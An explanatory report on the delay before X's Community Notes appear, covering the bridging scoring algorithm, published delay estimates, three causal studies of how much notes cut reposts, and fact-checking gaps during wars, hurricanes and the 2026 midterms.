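# How late Community Notes appear, and what the delay means for keeping AI behaviour rules current

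## How a note reaches a post, and where the hours go

Community Notes is a programme on X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they think misleading. X shows a note to everyone only after other volunteers, including people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past, have rated it helpful. The programme began in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and opened to users elsewhere at the end of 2022. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outside researchers can time the process. Meta has since adopted the code for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features.

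Agreement between opposing camps takes time, and posts spread quickly. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites earlier research that found a median of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of its note, while a post took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of its reposts. By that comparison, a typical note appears after most of the reposting is over. Anyone who tried to keep the written rules of AI systems current by having people with different viewpoints rate them continuously could face a similar delay. This is an inference from a different setting, but Community Notes has years of public data on how long such agreement takes.

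### From a post to a visible note

Suppose someone posts a two-year-old video of an explosion and presents it as this morning's news. Before it can get a note, a contributor (one of X's enrolled volunteers) has to see it and decide it needs context. Contributors must have had an account for six months, a verified phone number and no recent breach of X's rules, and they have to rate other people's notes for a while before X lets them write their own. X gives them a separate page of posts that need attention. Even so, *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), in which Twitter's own staff described the system, reports that most notes and ratings in the pilot came from people who had seen the post during their ordinary use of Twitter. A post therefore has to spread before it reaches someone willing to write a note.

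The contributor writes a note of at most 280 characters, explaining that the video is old and perhaps linking to the original report. The note's status is now Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see it. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and it needs at least five ratings before X will consider displaying it.

About once an hour, X's program recalculates the scores of some three million notes from the ratings of about 1.5 million people (Laprevotte 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). If the note about the video meets the conditions, it gains helpful status. X holds it briefly in a preview state, then shows it beneath the post. Laprevotte estimates that new ratings take about 20 minutes to reach the program and that the preview adds about 45 minutes. People who engaged with the post before the note appeared get a notification containing the note.

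A note's status can still change until two weeks after the note's creation, when X locks it permanently. Laprevotte distinguishes between when a note meets the conditions, when the public first sees it and when it locks. A study that confuses these times can be wrong by days.

### The scoring rule

In the early pilot X simply counted votes, and a note passed if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large enough group of like-minded people could meet that bar alone. Wojcik and colleagues replaced it with a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that rewards agreement among raters who usually disagree. It treats every rating as a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and predicts that number as a sum:

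predicted rating = overall mean + rater generosity + note score + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean measures how readily contributors in general rate notes helpful. Rater generosity is how much more lenient or severe one person is than that average. The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers whose product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, so the formula predicts a higher rating from people who share the note's viewpoint and a lower one from people who oppose it. The note score is the part of the ratings that these other terms don't explain, and X uses it to judge the note.

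The program uses only the ratings, with no information about contributors' politics. It searches for the values for each rater and each note that best predict the ratings people gave. Contributors whose past ratings conflict end up far apart on the viewpoint scale. The scale has one dimension. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second, the prediction error on ratings held back for testing fell only from 0.076 to 0.073.

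The program minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty's weight is 0.15 for the mean, the generosity terms and the note score, but only 0.03 for the viewpoints. The program therefore attributes support to viewpoints when they can explain it. Wojcik and colleagues chose these weights deliberately because they preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones.

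A note needs a score of at least 0.40 in the main scorer to get helpful status. Under the 2022 rules, a note scoring −0.08 or less was marked "not helpful", and a note scoring between the two thresholds stayed in Needs More Ratings. To get helpful status in the main scorer, a note must now also have a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 and pass further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X also runs other scorers alongside the main one.

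For example, suppose notes A and B each have ten ratings, all "helpful", which counts as 1. The overall mean is 0.2 and every rater has average generosity, so the note score and the viewpoints must account for the remaining 0.8 of each rating. The raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8.

All ten of note A's ratings come from the +0.8 camp. The program could set the note score to 0.8, at a penalty of 0.15 × 0.8², or 0.096. It could also leave the score at zero and give the note a viewpoint of 1.0, since 0.8 × 1.0 is also 0.8, at a penalty of only 0.03. Combining a note score of 0.19 with a viewpoint of 0.76 gives the lowest penalty, about 0.023. Note A's score is therefore well below the 0.40 it needs to appear. Fifty more "helpful" ratings from the same camp would barely change the score, because the same viewpoint explains them too.

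Note B has five ratings from each camp. A viewpoint of 0.76 would raise the predictions for one camp by 0.61 and lower them for the other by the same amount, although both camps gave the note full marks. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the viewpoint terms of opposed raters counteracting each other. The best viewpoint for note B is zero, so nearly all of the 0.8 goes into the note score, and the note passes with a score of about 0.79.

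This calculation keeps the rater values fixed and applies each penalty once per note. X's live settings pull the scores of notes with few ratings further towards zero. The calculation also assumes that the camps are strongly opposed. If note A's ten supporters had a milder viewpoint of 0.35, its score would be about 0.49, which is above the threshold, but it would then fail the viewpoint condition because its own viewpoint would be 0.86.

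The rule delays notes, since each one has to wait for people from the other side to find it and like it. There is some evidence that it also selects more effective notes. In December 2021 Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some of them misleading posts with notes and others the same posts without. Notes that the bridging algorithm picked made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes that the old 84% rule would have picked. Republicans rated the algorithm's choices about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. The survey covered only 38 notes, all from the small American pilot.

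### Where the hours go

*The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), an interview with the X team that built the system, divides the delay into the "organic time" in which people notice a post and rate its note, and the time the computer needs to score the note. By Laprevotte's estimates, scoring and the hold together now take little more than an hour, and the rest of the delay is organic time.

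*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) measures delays for notes from January 2023 to May 2025 whose status had locked as helpful or not helpful. The median time from a note being written to it reaching helpful status was 6.2 hours, and the mean was 21.7. The median time from a post to its first helpful note was 15.3 hours, and the mean was 65.7. The gap of about nine hours between the medians suggests that more than half of a typical wait passes before anyone writes the note that will succeed. This is a rough estimate, because medians do not subtract exactly and the shorter interval is measured per note and the longer one per post.

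*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a study of health misinformation, measured the two human stages separately for 30,791 English notes on 25,484 posts about topics such as vaccines, diets and disease outbreaks. The first note arrived a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and the first verdict of helpful or not helpful came a median of 7.2 hours after that. The paper's headline delay of 17.6 hours is the sum of these two medians, which can differ from the median total time from post to verdict.

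Writing a note typically takes longer than rating it, but in the slowest cases rating takes longer. The fastest quarter of health posts had a first note within 3.4 hours, and the fastest quarter of verdicts took no more than 3.6 hours. One post in ten waited more than 49.1 hours for a note, while one verdict in ten took more than 76.4 hours. A tool that drafted notes instantly would therefore help the typical post a good deal, but it would do much less for a note that waits three days for raters to agree.

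Delays in writing and rating are also linked. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues sorted notes by how long after the post they were written. The later a note was written, the longer it then took to reach helpful status if it succeeded (a rank correlation of 0.86), and the smaller the share of notes that succeeded (−0.51). A likely reason is that raters, like writers, mostly come across posts in their ordinary feeds, so few people are left to rate a note once the post has dropped out of those feeds. Harder claims might also attract later notes, and the correlation cannot separate the two explanations.

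### Why published delays run from hours to two weeks

Published estimates of the average delay of Community Notes differ widely. Truong and colleagues give 26 hours. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), a non-profit research group, gives 14 days in its July 2025 report *A Deep Dive into X's Community Notes*, which covered 1.76 million notes.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Notes | Median | Mean |
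|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Writing of the note | Helpful status | January 2023 to May 2025 | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post | First helpful note | January 2023 to May 2025 | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours |
| Wu and colleagues | Post | First note, not yet public | English health notes to August 2025 | 10.4 hours | – |
| Wu and colleagues | First note | First verdict, helpful or not | English health notes to August 2025 | 7.2 hours | – |
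| Truong and colleagues | Not stated | Publication | January 2021 to January 2025 | – | 26 hours |
| DDIA | Submission of the note | Publication "in a definite way" | 2025 | – | 14 days |

Much of the spread in reported delays comes from the choice of starting point. Readers of a post care about the display delay, which is the time from the post's publication until a note first becomes visible to everyone. Researchers studying how fast raters work measure from when the note is written, which shortens the median by nine or ten hours. The distinction is easily lost. Truong and colleagues, for example, took a figure of 26 hours from an earlier study and gave no starting point. Laprevotte repeats it as the time since the post, but it is much closer to the mean that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found from the writing of the note (21.7 hours) than to their mean from the post (65.7 hours).

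The choice between mean and median matters even more. Most successful notes appear within a day, but a few appear on posts that are already weeks old and pull the mean far upwards. In Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data, the mean delay after posting is more than four times the median, so the median better describes an ordinary noted post.

Researchers also disagree about which event marks the end of the delay. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the first verdict, whether "helpful" or "not helpful", as Wu and colleagues do, although a "not helpful" verdict never makes a note public. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that "not helpful" verdicts came a median of 5.0 hours after a note was written, slightly sooner than "helpful" ones, but their mean delay was 43.7 hours, about twice that of "helpful" verdicts.

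DDIA's two-week figure probably measures the time until X locks a note's status, rather than the time until the note is displayed. X locks the status two weeks after a note's creation, so notes that get displayed normally appear within 14 days. An average of 14 days would mean that practically all of them had appeared at the last moment, and the medians of a few hours rule that out. DDIA's phrase "in a definite way" also suggests that the figure refers to the final status.

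The two-week lock may also explain DDIA's figure for 2022, an average of more than 100 days. X announced the lock in January 2023 and applied it retroactively to older notes, so a note from spring 2022 would have locked many months after its author wrote it. This is an inference from the dates, but it accounts for both of DDIA's figures and the apparent improvement between them.

Later accounts soon left out the qualifying phrase. Chopra (2025), in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*, a report for the news agency AFP, said a note takes 14 days "to go live". In December 2025 DDIA's director repeated the figure as the average time from submission to publication in advice to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. *DDIA Public Comment to the Meta Oversight Board on Community-Driven Content Moderation* (Braga, 2025) used the figure to argue that corrections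 arrive too late to be of much use. The concern is reasonable at 15 hours too, but 14 days is about fifteen times the mean time from writing to helpful status that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues measured.

Experienced contributors can attach a note to an image or video instead of a single post. X then shows the note on every post with matching media, sometimes within minutes of the post's appearance. If the old explosion video already had such a note, the next person to post it would get the correction almost at once. Baxter and colleagues point out that statistics from the public data often leave these matches out, which makes the published delays look longer than those readers experience.

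### The notes that never appear

A much larger omission has the opposite effect. The delays in the table cover only notes that reached some outcome, except for the 10.4 hours to a first health note, which counts notes regardless of their later outcome. About nine in ten notes never reach the public. Laprevotte counts 91,670 published notes among the 857,256 that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, or 10.7%. For earlier years, DDIA found that more than 90% of notes were not shown publicly, and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found 88.5% still in Needs More Ratings. Truong and colleagues report that the share of helpful notes fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

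A post can attract several notes, so the success rate is slightly higher for posts than for notes. Of the posts with at least one proposed note up to January 2025, 13.55% received a helpful one. Most notes never appear, so there is no median delay across all notes. A figure such as 15.3 hours covers only the minority that do appear.

Leaving out posts that never get a helpful note can also hide why they don't get one. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) tested whether posts that are hard to fact-check get notes more slowly. The analysis followed every post for 24 hours, whether or not it got a helpful note. Each additional point of difficulty on a five-point scale cut the rate at which posts received a first helpful note by about 23%. Among the posts that did get one, difficulty made no detectable difference to speed, so timing only those posts would have missed the effect.

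Some notes fail because hardly anyone sees them. DDIA found that the share of English notes with no ratings rose from 8% of those written in 2024 to 17% by early 2025, while the Spanish share fell from 37% to 15%. Other notes, like note A, get ratings from only one side. Contributors also write notes arguing that a post is not misleading, but these can never appear because X displays only notes that say a post is misleading.

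People disagree about whether so low a share is a fault. Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, thinks it is "probably a good thing", because many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written, and a note that opponents reject is unlikely to inform them. Truong and colleagues tested how many good notes go unpublished by running X's published code on simulated ratings, where they knew each note's true quality. The simulation had 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on X. Under every condition they tried, the program left more than 40% of the deserving notes unpublished. Simulated raters are simpler than real ones, so the percentage does not transfer directly to X. But in a smaller simulation where every rater rated every note, the loss fell to 1.3%, which suggests that more good notes go unpublished because they get too few ratings than because the algorithm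 requires agreement.

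## Two studies of what late notes still prevent

A note that appears 15 or 18 hours after a post can still persuade some people not to share the post. Researchers measure this effect in two ways, which give very different percentages. The reduction after display is the percentage by which a note cuts the engagement that would have come after it appeared. The overall reduction is the percentage by which it cuts the post's total engagement, including engagement from before the note appeared. Suppose a post would have received 1,000 reposts without a note, 800 of them before the note appears. If the note halves the remaining 200, it prevents 100 reposts, so the reduction after display is 50% and the overall reduction is 10%.

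Both measures need an estimate of how the post would have spread without a note. A randomised experiment is the obvious way to get that estimate, and Twitter's staff ran one during the pilot. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts*, report that posts in the experiment got 25 to 34% fewer retweets when a note was visible, but they advise caution because Twitter did not release the data. Such experiments can also understate a note's effect on spread. If someone who sees the note decides not to repost, their followers may never come across the post, even if those followers are in the group from which the experimenters hide notes. Reposts then fall in that group too, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

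Two later studies avoided this problem by comparing whole posts that received notes with whole posts that did not.

### Matching noted posts with similar ones

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) covers 237,180 English posts. The posts date from 6 October 2022, when notes became visible to everyone in the United States, to 11 June 2024. Contributors had proposed notes on all of them, but only 36,082 posts got a publicly visible note. The team collected minute-by-minute repost counts for the first 36 hours after each post appeared.

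They then paired each noted post with a similar post that had no visible note, matching on features of the account, such as its number of followers, and of the post, such as its topic and emotional tone. They also gave each comparison post a "virtual" display time. If a note appeared ten hours after the noted post went up, the comparison began ten hours after its partner went up as well.

The method is called difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in the other. In an invented example, both groups average 100 reposts an hour before the notes are displayed. Afterwards, the noted posts average 20 an hour. The comparison posts average 50, because reposts slow down as posts age. The noted posts kept 20% of their earlier rate but would have kept 50% without notes, so the notes prevented 60% of the reposts they would otherwise have received.

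Chuai and colleagues estimated this with a regression model:

log(expected reposts) = β₀ + β₁ × noted + β₂ × after + β₃ × (noted × after) + β₄ × post age + post effect

"Noted" is 1 for posts that received a note and 0 for their partners. "After" is 1 for the hours following display and 0 for the hours before it. The post effect accounts for differences in popularity that the matching missed. The coefficient β₃ measures the extra change in noted posts after display, and e^β₃ − 1 converts it into a percentage. The result was a 61.2% fall in reposts over the twelve hours after display.

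The reduction in reposts grew with time, from 36.3% in the first hour after display to 53.0% in the second and 67.4% in the twelfth. One likely reason is that each prevented repost also prevents the further reposts it would have led to. X's published recommendation code contains no penalty for noted posts, so Chuai and colleagues attribute the reduction to users' choices.

Reposts fell by almost the same amount among left-leaning users (62.5%) and right-leaning users (62.6%). Prior contact with the post's author made more difference, with reposts falling by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and 58.6% among people who had. Notes also had less effect on posts about politics and posts from accounts with many followers.

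Most notes appeared after the period when they could have prevented the most reposts. The median delay before a note appeared was 18.1 hours and the mean was 62.9. The half-life of a post, the age at which it has received half of its reposts from the 36-hour period, was 6.25 hours for noted posts and 5.75 hours for the others. Only 13.5% of helpful notes appeared within 5.75 hours and only 5.2% within four. The earliest took 74 minutes, which suggests the data leave out notes that X attached almost immediately to repeated images or videos.

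To find the overall reduction, Chuai and colleagues used the model to predict how many reposts each noted post would have received without its note. The overall reduction averaged 14.9%, with a median of 10.1%. An earlier preprint, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), gave slightly different figures: 237,677 posts, a 62.0% reduction after display and a 15.3% overall reduction.

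The 14.9% is an average of percentages, in which a post with 50 reposts counts as much as one with 50,000. The effect is larger in the raw totals, where noted posts averaged 1,792 reposts against a predicted 2,222 without notes, a reduction of 19.4%. Notes therefore prevented a somewhat larger share of reposts on widely shared posts. Renault and colleagues noticed that notes appear sooner on highly visible posts, which would explain the difference.

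Both percentages leave out posts that never got a visible note, which were about 85% of the sample. If notes prevented 430 reposts on each of the 36,082 noted posts, they prevented about 15.5 million in total, while all the posts in the study received more than 431 million. By this rough calculation, notes prevented about 3.5% of the reposts of all posts on which contributors had proposed a note. Many of those posts may not have deserved a note, so 3.5% is too low as a measure of how much misleading content the programme stopped. But the result depends heavily on which posts are counted.

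These figures also leave out some of the benefit. Chuai and colleagues found that a visible note raised the odds of an author deleting the post by 94.3%, which they estimated by comparing posts whose notes scored just above and just below the 0.40 threshold. X's data don't include deletion times, so nobody can work out how many reposts the deletions prevented. Renault and colleagues found a similar effect, and for this reason they think their own estimate of the effect on reposts is a lower bound.

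### Building a stand-in for each post

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) used a different method on a smaller sample. They followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They tracked likes, replies and views as well as reposts.

Chuai and colleagues paired each noted post with one other post. Slaughter and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of several posts without notes. They chose the weights so that the blend's engagement followed the noted post's as closely as possible until the note appeared. After that, they used the blend to estimate what would have happened without the note.

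In an invented example, a post has 100 reposts after one hour and 180 after two, when its note appears. Two other posts never get notes. At the same ages, post P has 80 and 150 reposts, and post Q has 120 and 210. Neither is a good match alone, but an equal blend of the two has exactly 100 and 180. If P ends with 300 reposts and Q with 500, the blend ends with 400. If the noted post ends with 290, the estimate is that its note prevented 110 reposts. That is half of the 220 that would have come after the note appeared, and 27.5% of the full 400.

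A blend can reproduce the shape of a post's early spread, including an unusually fast start or a late surge, which matching on followers and topic cannot guarantee. But fitting a blend requires enough history from before the note. The fastest notes leave the least history, and many different blends can match a post over one or two hours and then diverge.

Across the noted posts, reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared and by 11.6% overall. Likes fell by 44.1% after a note appeared, but views fell by less, partly because people continue to come across a post without sharing it. These later readers see the correction beneath the post, and a count of prevented reposts leaves out any benefit to them.

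Slaughter and colleagues also divided the noted posts into four groups by how long the note took to appear. The overall reduction was 24.9% in the fastest quarter, 12.3% in the next, 4.3% in the third and 0.1% in the slowest.

Posts whose notes appeared after more than 47 hours got more views and replies than their synthetic controls predicted. The late notes may have drawn attention to forgotten posts, or renewed attention to the posts may have led to the notes. For example, if a politician quotes a two-day-old post and it starts to spread again, contributors may see it and rate its waiting note, which then appears during the surge. The synthetic control is fitted only to the post's earlier history and doesn't include the surge, so the note would seem to have increased engagement.

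### How far the estimates agree

Renault and colleagues made a third estimate that helps check the other two. Their main comparison covered English posts from December 2022 to December 2023 whose notes scored close to the display threshold. The notes were visible on 575 posts, where they scored between 0.40 and 0.43, and hidden on 711, where they scored between 0.37 and 0.40. Retweets fell by 49.1% after a note was displayed. In a separate analysis, the team paired 1,700 noted posts with posts that had spread almost identically until the note appeared, and found a fall of 52.4%. They estimated the overall reduction at about 16 to 21%.

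| Study | Posts from | Comparison | Reduction in reposts after display | Overall reduction in reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2023 | Posts whose notes narrowly missed the threshold | 49.1% | 16.3% to 20.8% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | March to June 2023 | Weighted blend of posts without notes | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Chuai and colleagues | October 2022 to June 2024 | Matched posts without notes | 61.2% | 14.9% |

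The gap between 46.1% and 61.2% arises mostly because the studies cover different dates. In their preprint, Chuai and colleagues estimated that the reduction after display was 24.5% for posts from the first month after the American launch and 70.5% for posts from the twenty-first month. For the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, Chuai and colleagues' monthly estimates were 55.2%, 49.6%, 45.6% and 47.5%, so two different methods gave similar results for the same period. Chuai and colleagues attribute part of the later increase in the reduction to improvements in the programme, such as faster notes.

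Each method depends on an assumption that nobody can check directly. Chuai and colleagues assume that noted posts would have slowed down at the same rate as their partners if no note had appeared. The two groups did follow similar trends in the four hours before display, and the result held when the team allowed them to diverge afterwards by up to twice the largest difference seen beforehand. Slaughter and colleagues assume that a blend which followed a post before its note would have continued to follow it without the note. Renault and colleagues assume that a post whose note scored 0.39 resembles one whose note scored 0.41. This assumption is perhaps the easiest of the three to accept, but the method only measures the effect of notes that barely passed, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes with higher scores had larger effects.

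All three methods would give biased estimates if something else affected the spread of posts just as their notes appeared. For example, a news report debunking a rumour could make people stop sharing the post and also lead contributors to approve its note. The estimated effect of the note would then include some of the report's effect. A new surge of attention, as in the case of the politician, would make the note's effect look smaller than it was. The measured effect grows gradually in the hours after a note is displayed, which is consistent with the note causing it but doesn't rule out these other influences.

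The studies are also not fully independent, because Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément co-wrote Chuai and colleagues' paper as well as their own. The agreement with Slaughter and colleagues is therefore a more valuable check than the agreement between those two papers.

The 61.2% also covers only some of the notes. Each post in the main comparison has sixteen hourly observations, four from before its note appeared and twelve from after, and the data end when a post is 36 hours old. A post could therefore be included only if its note appeared between about hour 4 and hour 24. Half of the 40,900 posts in the sample had notes, which implies that about 57% of all noted posts were included. The predicted totals seem to cover all the noted posts, including the quarter whose notes appeared after 36 hours, too late to prevent anything within the period measured.

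### What an hour is worth

A simple calculation shows why the same note can be worth so much more early on. Suppose that the number of reposts still to come halves every 5.75 hours, and that a note always prevents 61.2% of them. The overall reduction for a note that appears after t hours is then:

overall reduction = 61.2% × 2^(−t / 5.75)

| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Overall reduction |
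|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 79% | 48% |
| 6 hours | 49% | 30% |
| 18 hours | 11% | 7% |

This is an illustration, and real posts do not follow such a smooth curve. Under these assumptions, every 5.75 hours cut from the delay doubles the overall reduction. Saving an hour can therefore do more for notes that are already fast than for slow ones. Showing a note after 5 hours instead of 6 adds almost four percentage points to the overall reduction, while showing it after 17 hours instead of 18 adds less than one.

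Chuai and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation, using their model and the recorded spread of each post. They estimate that the overall reduction would have been 52.3% (53.1% in the preprint) if every note had appeared two hours after its post. The reduction shrank as the simulated delay grew and was no longer statistically significant beyond 24 hours.

The simulated 52.3% is a little higher than the 48% in the illustration, possibly because early notes reduce the remaining reposts more. In the preprint, notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post reduced later reposts by 68.0%, while those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours reduced them by 46.1%. Putting 68.0% into the formula gives 53% at hour two. Real posts may also spread more slowly at first than the smooth curve implies, which would leave more reposts for an early note to prevent.

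For longer delays, the illustration slightly underestimates the reduction. It gives an overall reduction of 7% at 18 hours, while the median in Chuai and colleagues' data was 10.1%, with a median delay of 18.1 hours. Real posts keep spreading for longer than the formula assumes. Renault and colleagues found that 20% of retweets were still to come after 16 hours, but the formula leaves only about 15%. For a note that appears after 47 hours, the formula gives an overall reduction of 0.2%, close to the 0.1% that Slaughter and colleagues found in their slowest quarter.

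Delays were not assigned to posts at random, however, so the differences between the four quarters may not be due to speed alone. Posts that get fast notes differ from posts that get slow ones, for instance because their claims are easier to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* found that difficult posts receive helpful notes at a lower rate. An obvious fake may get a note quickly, and people may also be readier to stop sharing it once the note appears. The 24.9% in the fastest quarter therefore measures the effect of notes on the posts that got them quickly, and posts that got notes later might not have benefited as much from the same speed.

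Part of the decline from 24.9% to 0.1% needs no such caution, because a note cannot prevent reposts that have already happened, whatever kind of post it is on. It is uncertain whether an early note also prevents a larger share of the reposts still to come, as the difference between 68.0% and 46.1% would suggest, because those two figures also come from different posts. The people who share a post on its second day may be more attached to its author or message than those who share it in the first few hours, or the posts that wait longest for a note may make claims that readers find harder to judge.

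The simulation has the same problem. It assumes the same notes on the same posts, only earlier, but so few real notes appeared within four hours that there is little direct evidence about how they would work. If posts whose notes came late are harder to correct, the 52.3% estimate is too high. The simulation also leaves out posts without a visible note. Based on the predicted totals, posts with a visible note would have received about 18% of the reposts in the whole sample. If all their notes had appeared at hour two, reposts across all posts with a proposed note would have fallen by roughly 9%. Faster notes would therefore leave most of the spread untouched unless more posts also received notes.

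### The claim that 80% comes before the note

People often summarise this research by saying that about 80% of the engagement with a misleading post happens before its note appears. The figure most likely comes from Renault and colleagues, who remark in their paper that notes take an average of 15 hours, by which time a tweet "has typically achieved almost 80% of its reach".

The remark combines the average delay of notes, 15.5 hours, with a separately measured curve of how quickly retweets accumulate, which reaches 50% after about 5 hours and 80% after 16. Renault and colleagues drew this curve from posts whose notes stayed in Needs More Ratings, because a visible note would have slowed the later spread and distorted the curve. The 80% therefore describes posts that never had a visible note. It also describes retweets, and the study did not measure views. Replies followed a similar curve,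 and quotes were somewhat slower.

Combining the averages also hides the variation between posts. If every note appeared after exactly 80% of its post's retweets, halving the rest would reduce the total by about 10%. Renault and colleagues used the actual time of each note and found a reduction of at least 16%. They attribute the difference to shorter delays on highly visible posts.

Dividing the overall reduction in reposts by the reduction after a note appears gives a rough estimate of the share of reposts still to come at that point.

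| Estimate | Calculation | Implied share of reposts before the note |
|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | 16.3 / 49.1 | 67% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | 11.6 / 46.1 | 75% |
| Chuai and colleagues, average of all noted posts | 14.9 / 61.2 | 76% |
| Chuai and colleagues, median noted post | 10.1 / 61.2 | 83% |
| Chuai and colleagues, total reposts | 19.4 / 61.2 | 68% |

These shares are approximate because the calculation assumes that early and late notes are equally effective. The median noted post gets about 80% of its reposts before the note appears. Across all reposts of noted posts, the share is closer to two-thirds, because the largest posts tend to get notes faster. Neither figure supports a claim about engagement in general.

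### Older and newer evidence

Researchers outside the company did not find an effect on real posts at first. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) examined posts from July 2021 to April 2023 in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, first released in 2023. They tested whether misleading posts got fewer retweets and likes after notes became visible in the United States in October 2022, and after the worldwide launch that December. They found no evidence of a reduction after either date, and suggested that notes were arriving too late to reduce engagement.

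Engagement declined after the worldwide launch for accurate posts as well as misleading ones. The decline disappeared when the team looked only at accounts whose posts had received fact-checks both before and after the launch. This suggests that contributors had started writing notes on different accounts, and that the notes themselves had little to do with the decline.

Renault and colleagues attribute the different result to the study's design. It used each post's final retweet and like counts, so it could not compare the post's spread before and after its note. Timing probably mattered too. If notes in the first two months cut later reposts by about 25%, and about a quarter of reposts were still to come, they would have cut total reposts by only about 6%. A change that small is hard to detect in total counts that vary enormously from post to post. Chuai and colleagues point out in their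 2026 paper that the early null result is therefore compatible with the later findings.

The newest posts in any of the four studies are from June 2024, although the journal versions appeared in 2025 and 2026. All the data therefore predate the faster scoring that X introduced in late 2024, and the estimates of the overall reduction may be out of date. The reduction after display could also have changed if faster approval altered which notes appear or how good they are.

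Newer causal research has mostly looked at what authors do after their posts receive notes. The University of Rochester describes a study by its researchers and colleagues at two other American universities, in which authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes only contributors could see. This is smaller than the 80% increase in deletions that Renault et al. estimated. The study gives no new figure for reposts.

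Receiving a note does not seem to change users' later posting habits. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed users from 28 days before a note appeared on their post to 28 days after, and compared them with users whose similar posts had no visible note. A note therefore seems to work mostly by limiting the further spread of its own post, which makes its timing more important. The study appeared in August 2026 but took its posts from earlier work on how notes affect spread, so it does not test the faster system either.

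More recent figures suggest that notes are still slow. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median of 15.3 hours from post to first helpful note, using data that included posts up to May 2025. *Asking Grok* (2026) found a median of 21 hours for posts on which users had put questions to X's built-in chatbot. People may ask the chatbot about unusually doubtful or complicated posts, so the higher median does not show that delays have grown. Under the illustration's assumptions, a note that appears after 15.3 hours gives an overall reduction of about 10%, and one that appears after 21 hours gives about 5%.

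## Notes during wars, hurricanes and elections

Most of the delays measured so far are averages across all kinds of posts. During a war, a disaster or an election, false claims spread faster than people can check them, and the people who could rate a note are often already on opposite sides. Four studies of X cover three such periods: the start of the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023, Hurricanes Helene and Milton in autumn 2024, and the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The studies selected posts in different ways, so their figures measure different things.

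### What each study counted

For *How Musk's X Is Failing To Stem the Surge of Misinformation* (2023), Bloomberg reporters searched X's public data for notes about the war from 7 to 21 October. They kept only notes with helpful status, then checked by hand whether the posts were false. They included video-game footage presented as combat, but excluded opinion and breaking news that later proved wrong. A typical note on the almost 400 remaining posts took more than seven hours to appear, and some took as long as 70.

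Bloomberg's figure of seven hours is about half the usual median. The posts were viral, and highly visible posts tend to get notes sooner. Several of Bloomberg's examples were also old videos, which a contributor can disprove with a link to the original. The figure therefore applies to clear fakes that many people saw. It doesn't measure how many false posts went without a note, because Bloomberg included only posts that had one.

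ProPublica's reporters studied the same war by starting with 200 debunked claims and reviewing 2,000 posts that repeated them. About 80% of the posts had no note, and more than 80 of the 200 claims never received one. X said during the war that notes were appearing faster and on far more posts, which could be true even if most false posts still had none.

The hurricane figures come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit group that studies extremism and disinformation. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) collected 50 popular posts that made false or harmful claims about the two storms and had more than 111 million views in total. Only 10% of the posts had a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours to appear.

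Ten percent of 50 posts is five, so the 46-hour figure is based on about five notes, and one or two more could have changed it a great deal. The report's summary calls it an average, while the main text calls it a median. ISD's median of 15.6 hours for a full year of noted English posts is much more reliable. The 10% is also imprecise, because even if ISD had drawn the posts at random, five out of 50 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The sample does show that false claims with very large audiences had no visible correction during a disaster.

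NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, published figures on false claims about the US midterms on 21 October 2026, two weeks before the vote. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% of the posts repeating such claims had no note and 13 had one, which implies a sample of about 188 posts. One of the false claims was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk, X's owner, had spread at least four of the claims, and none of those posts had a note.

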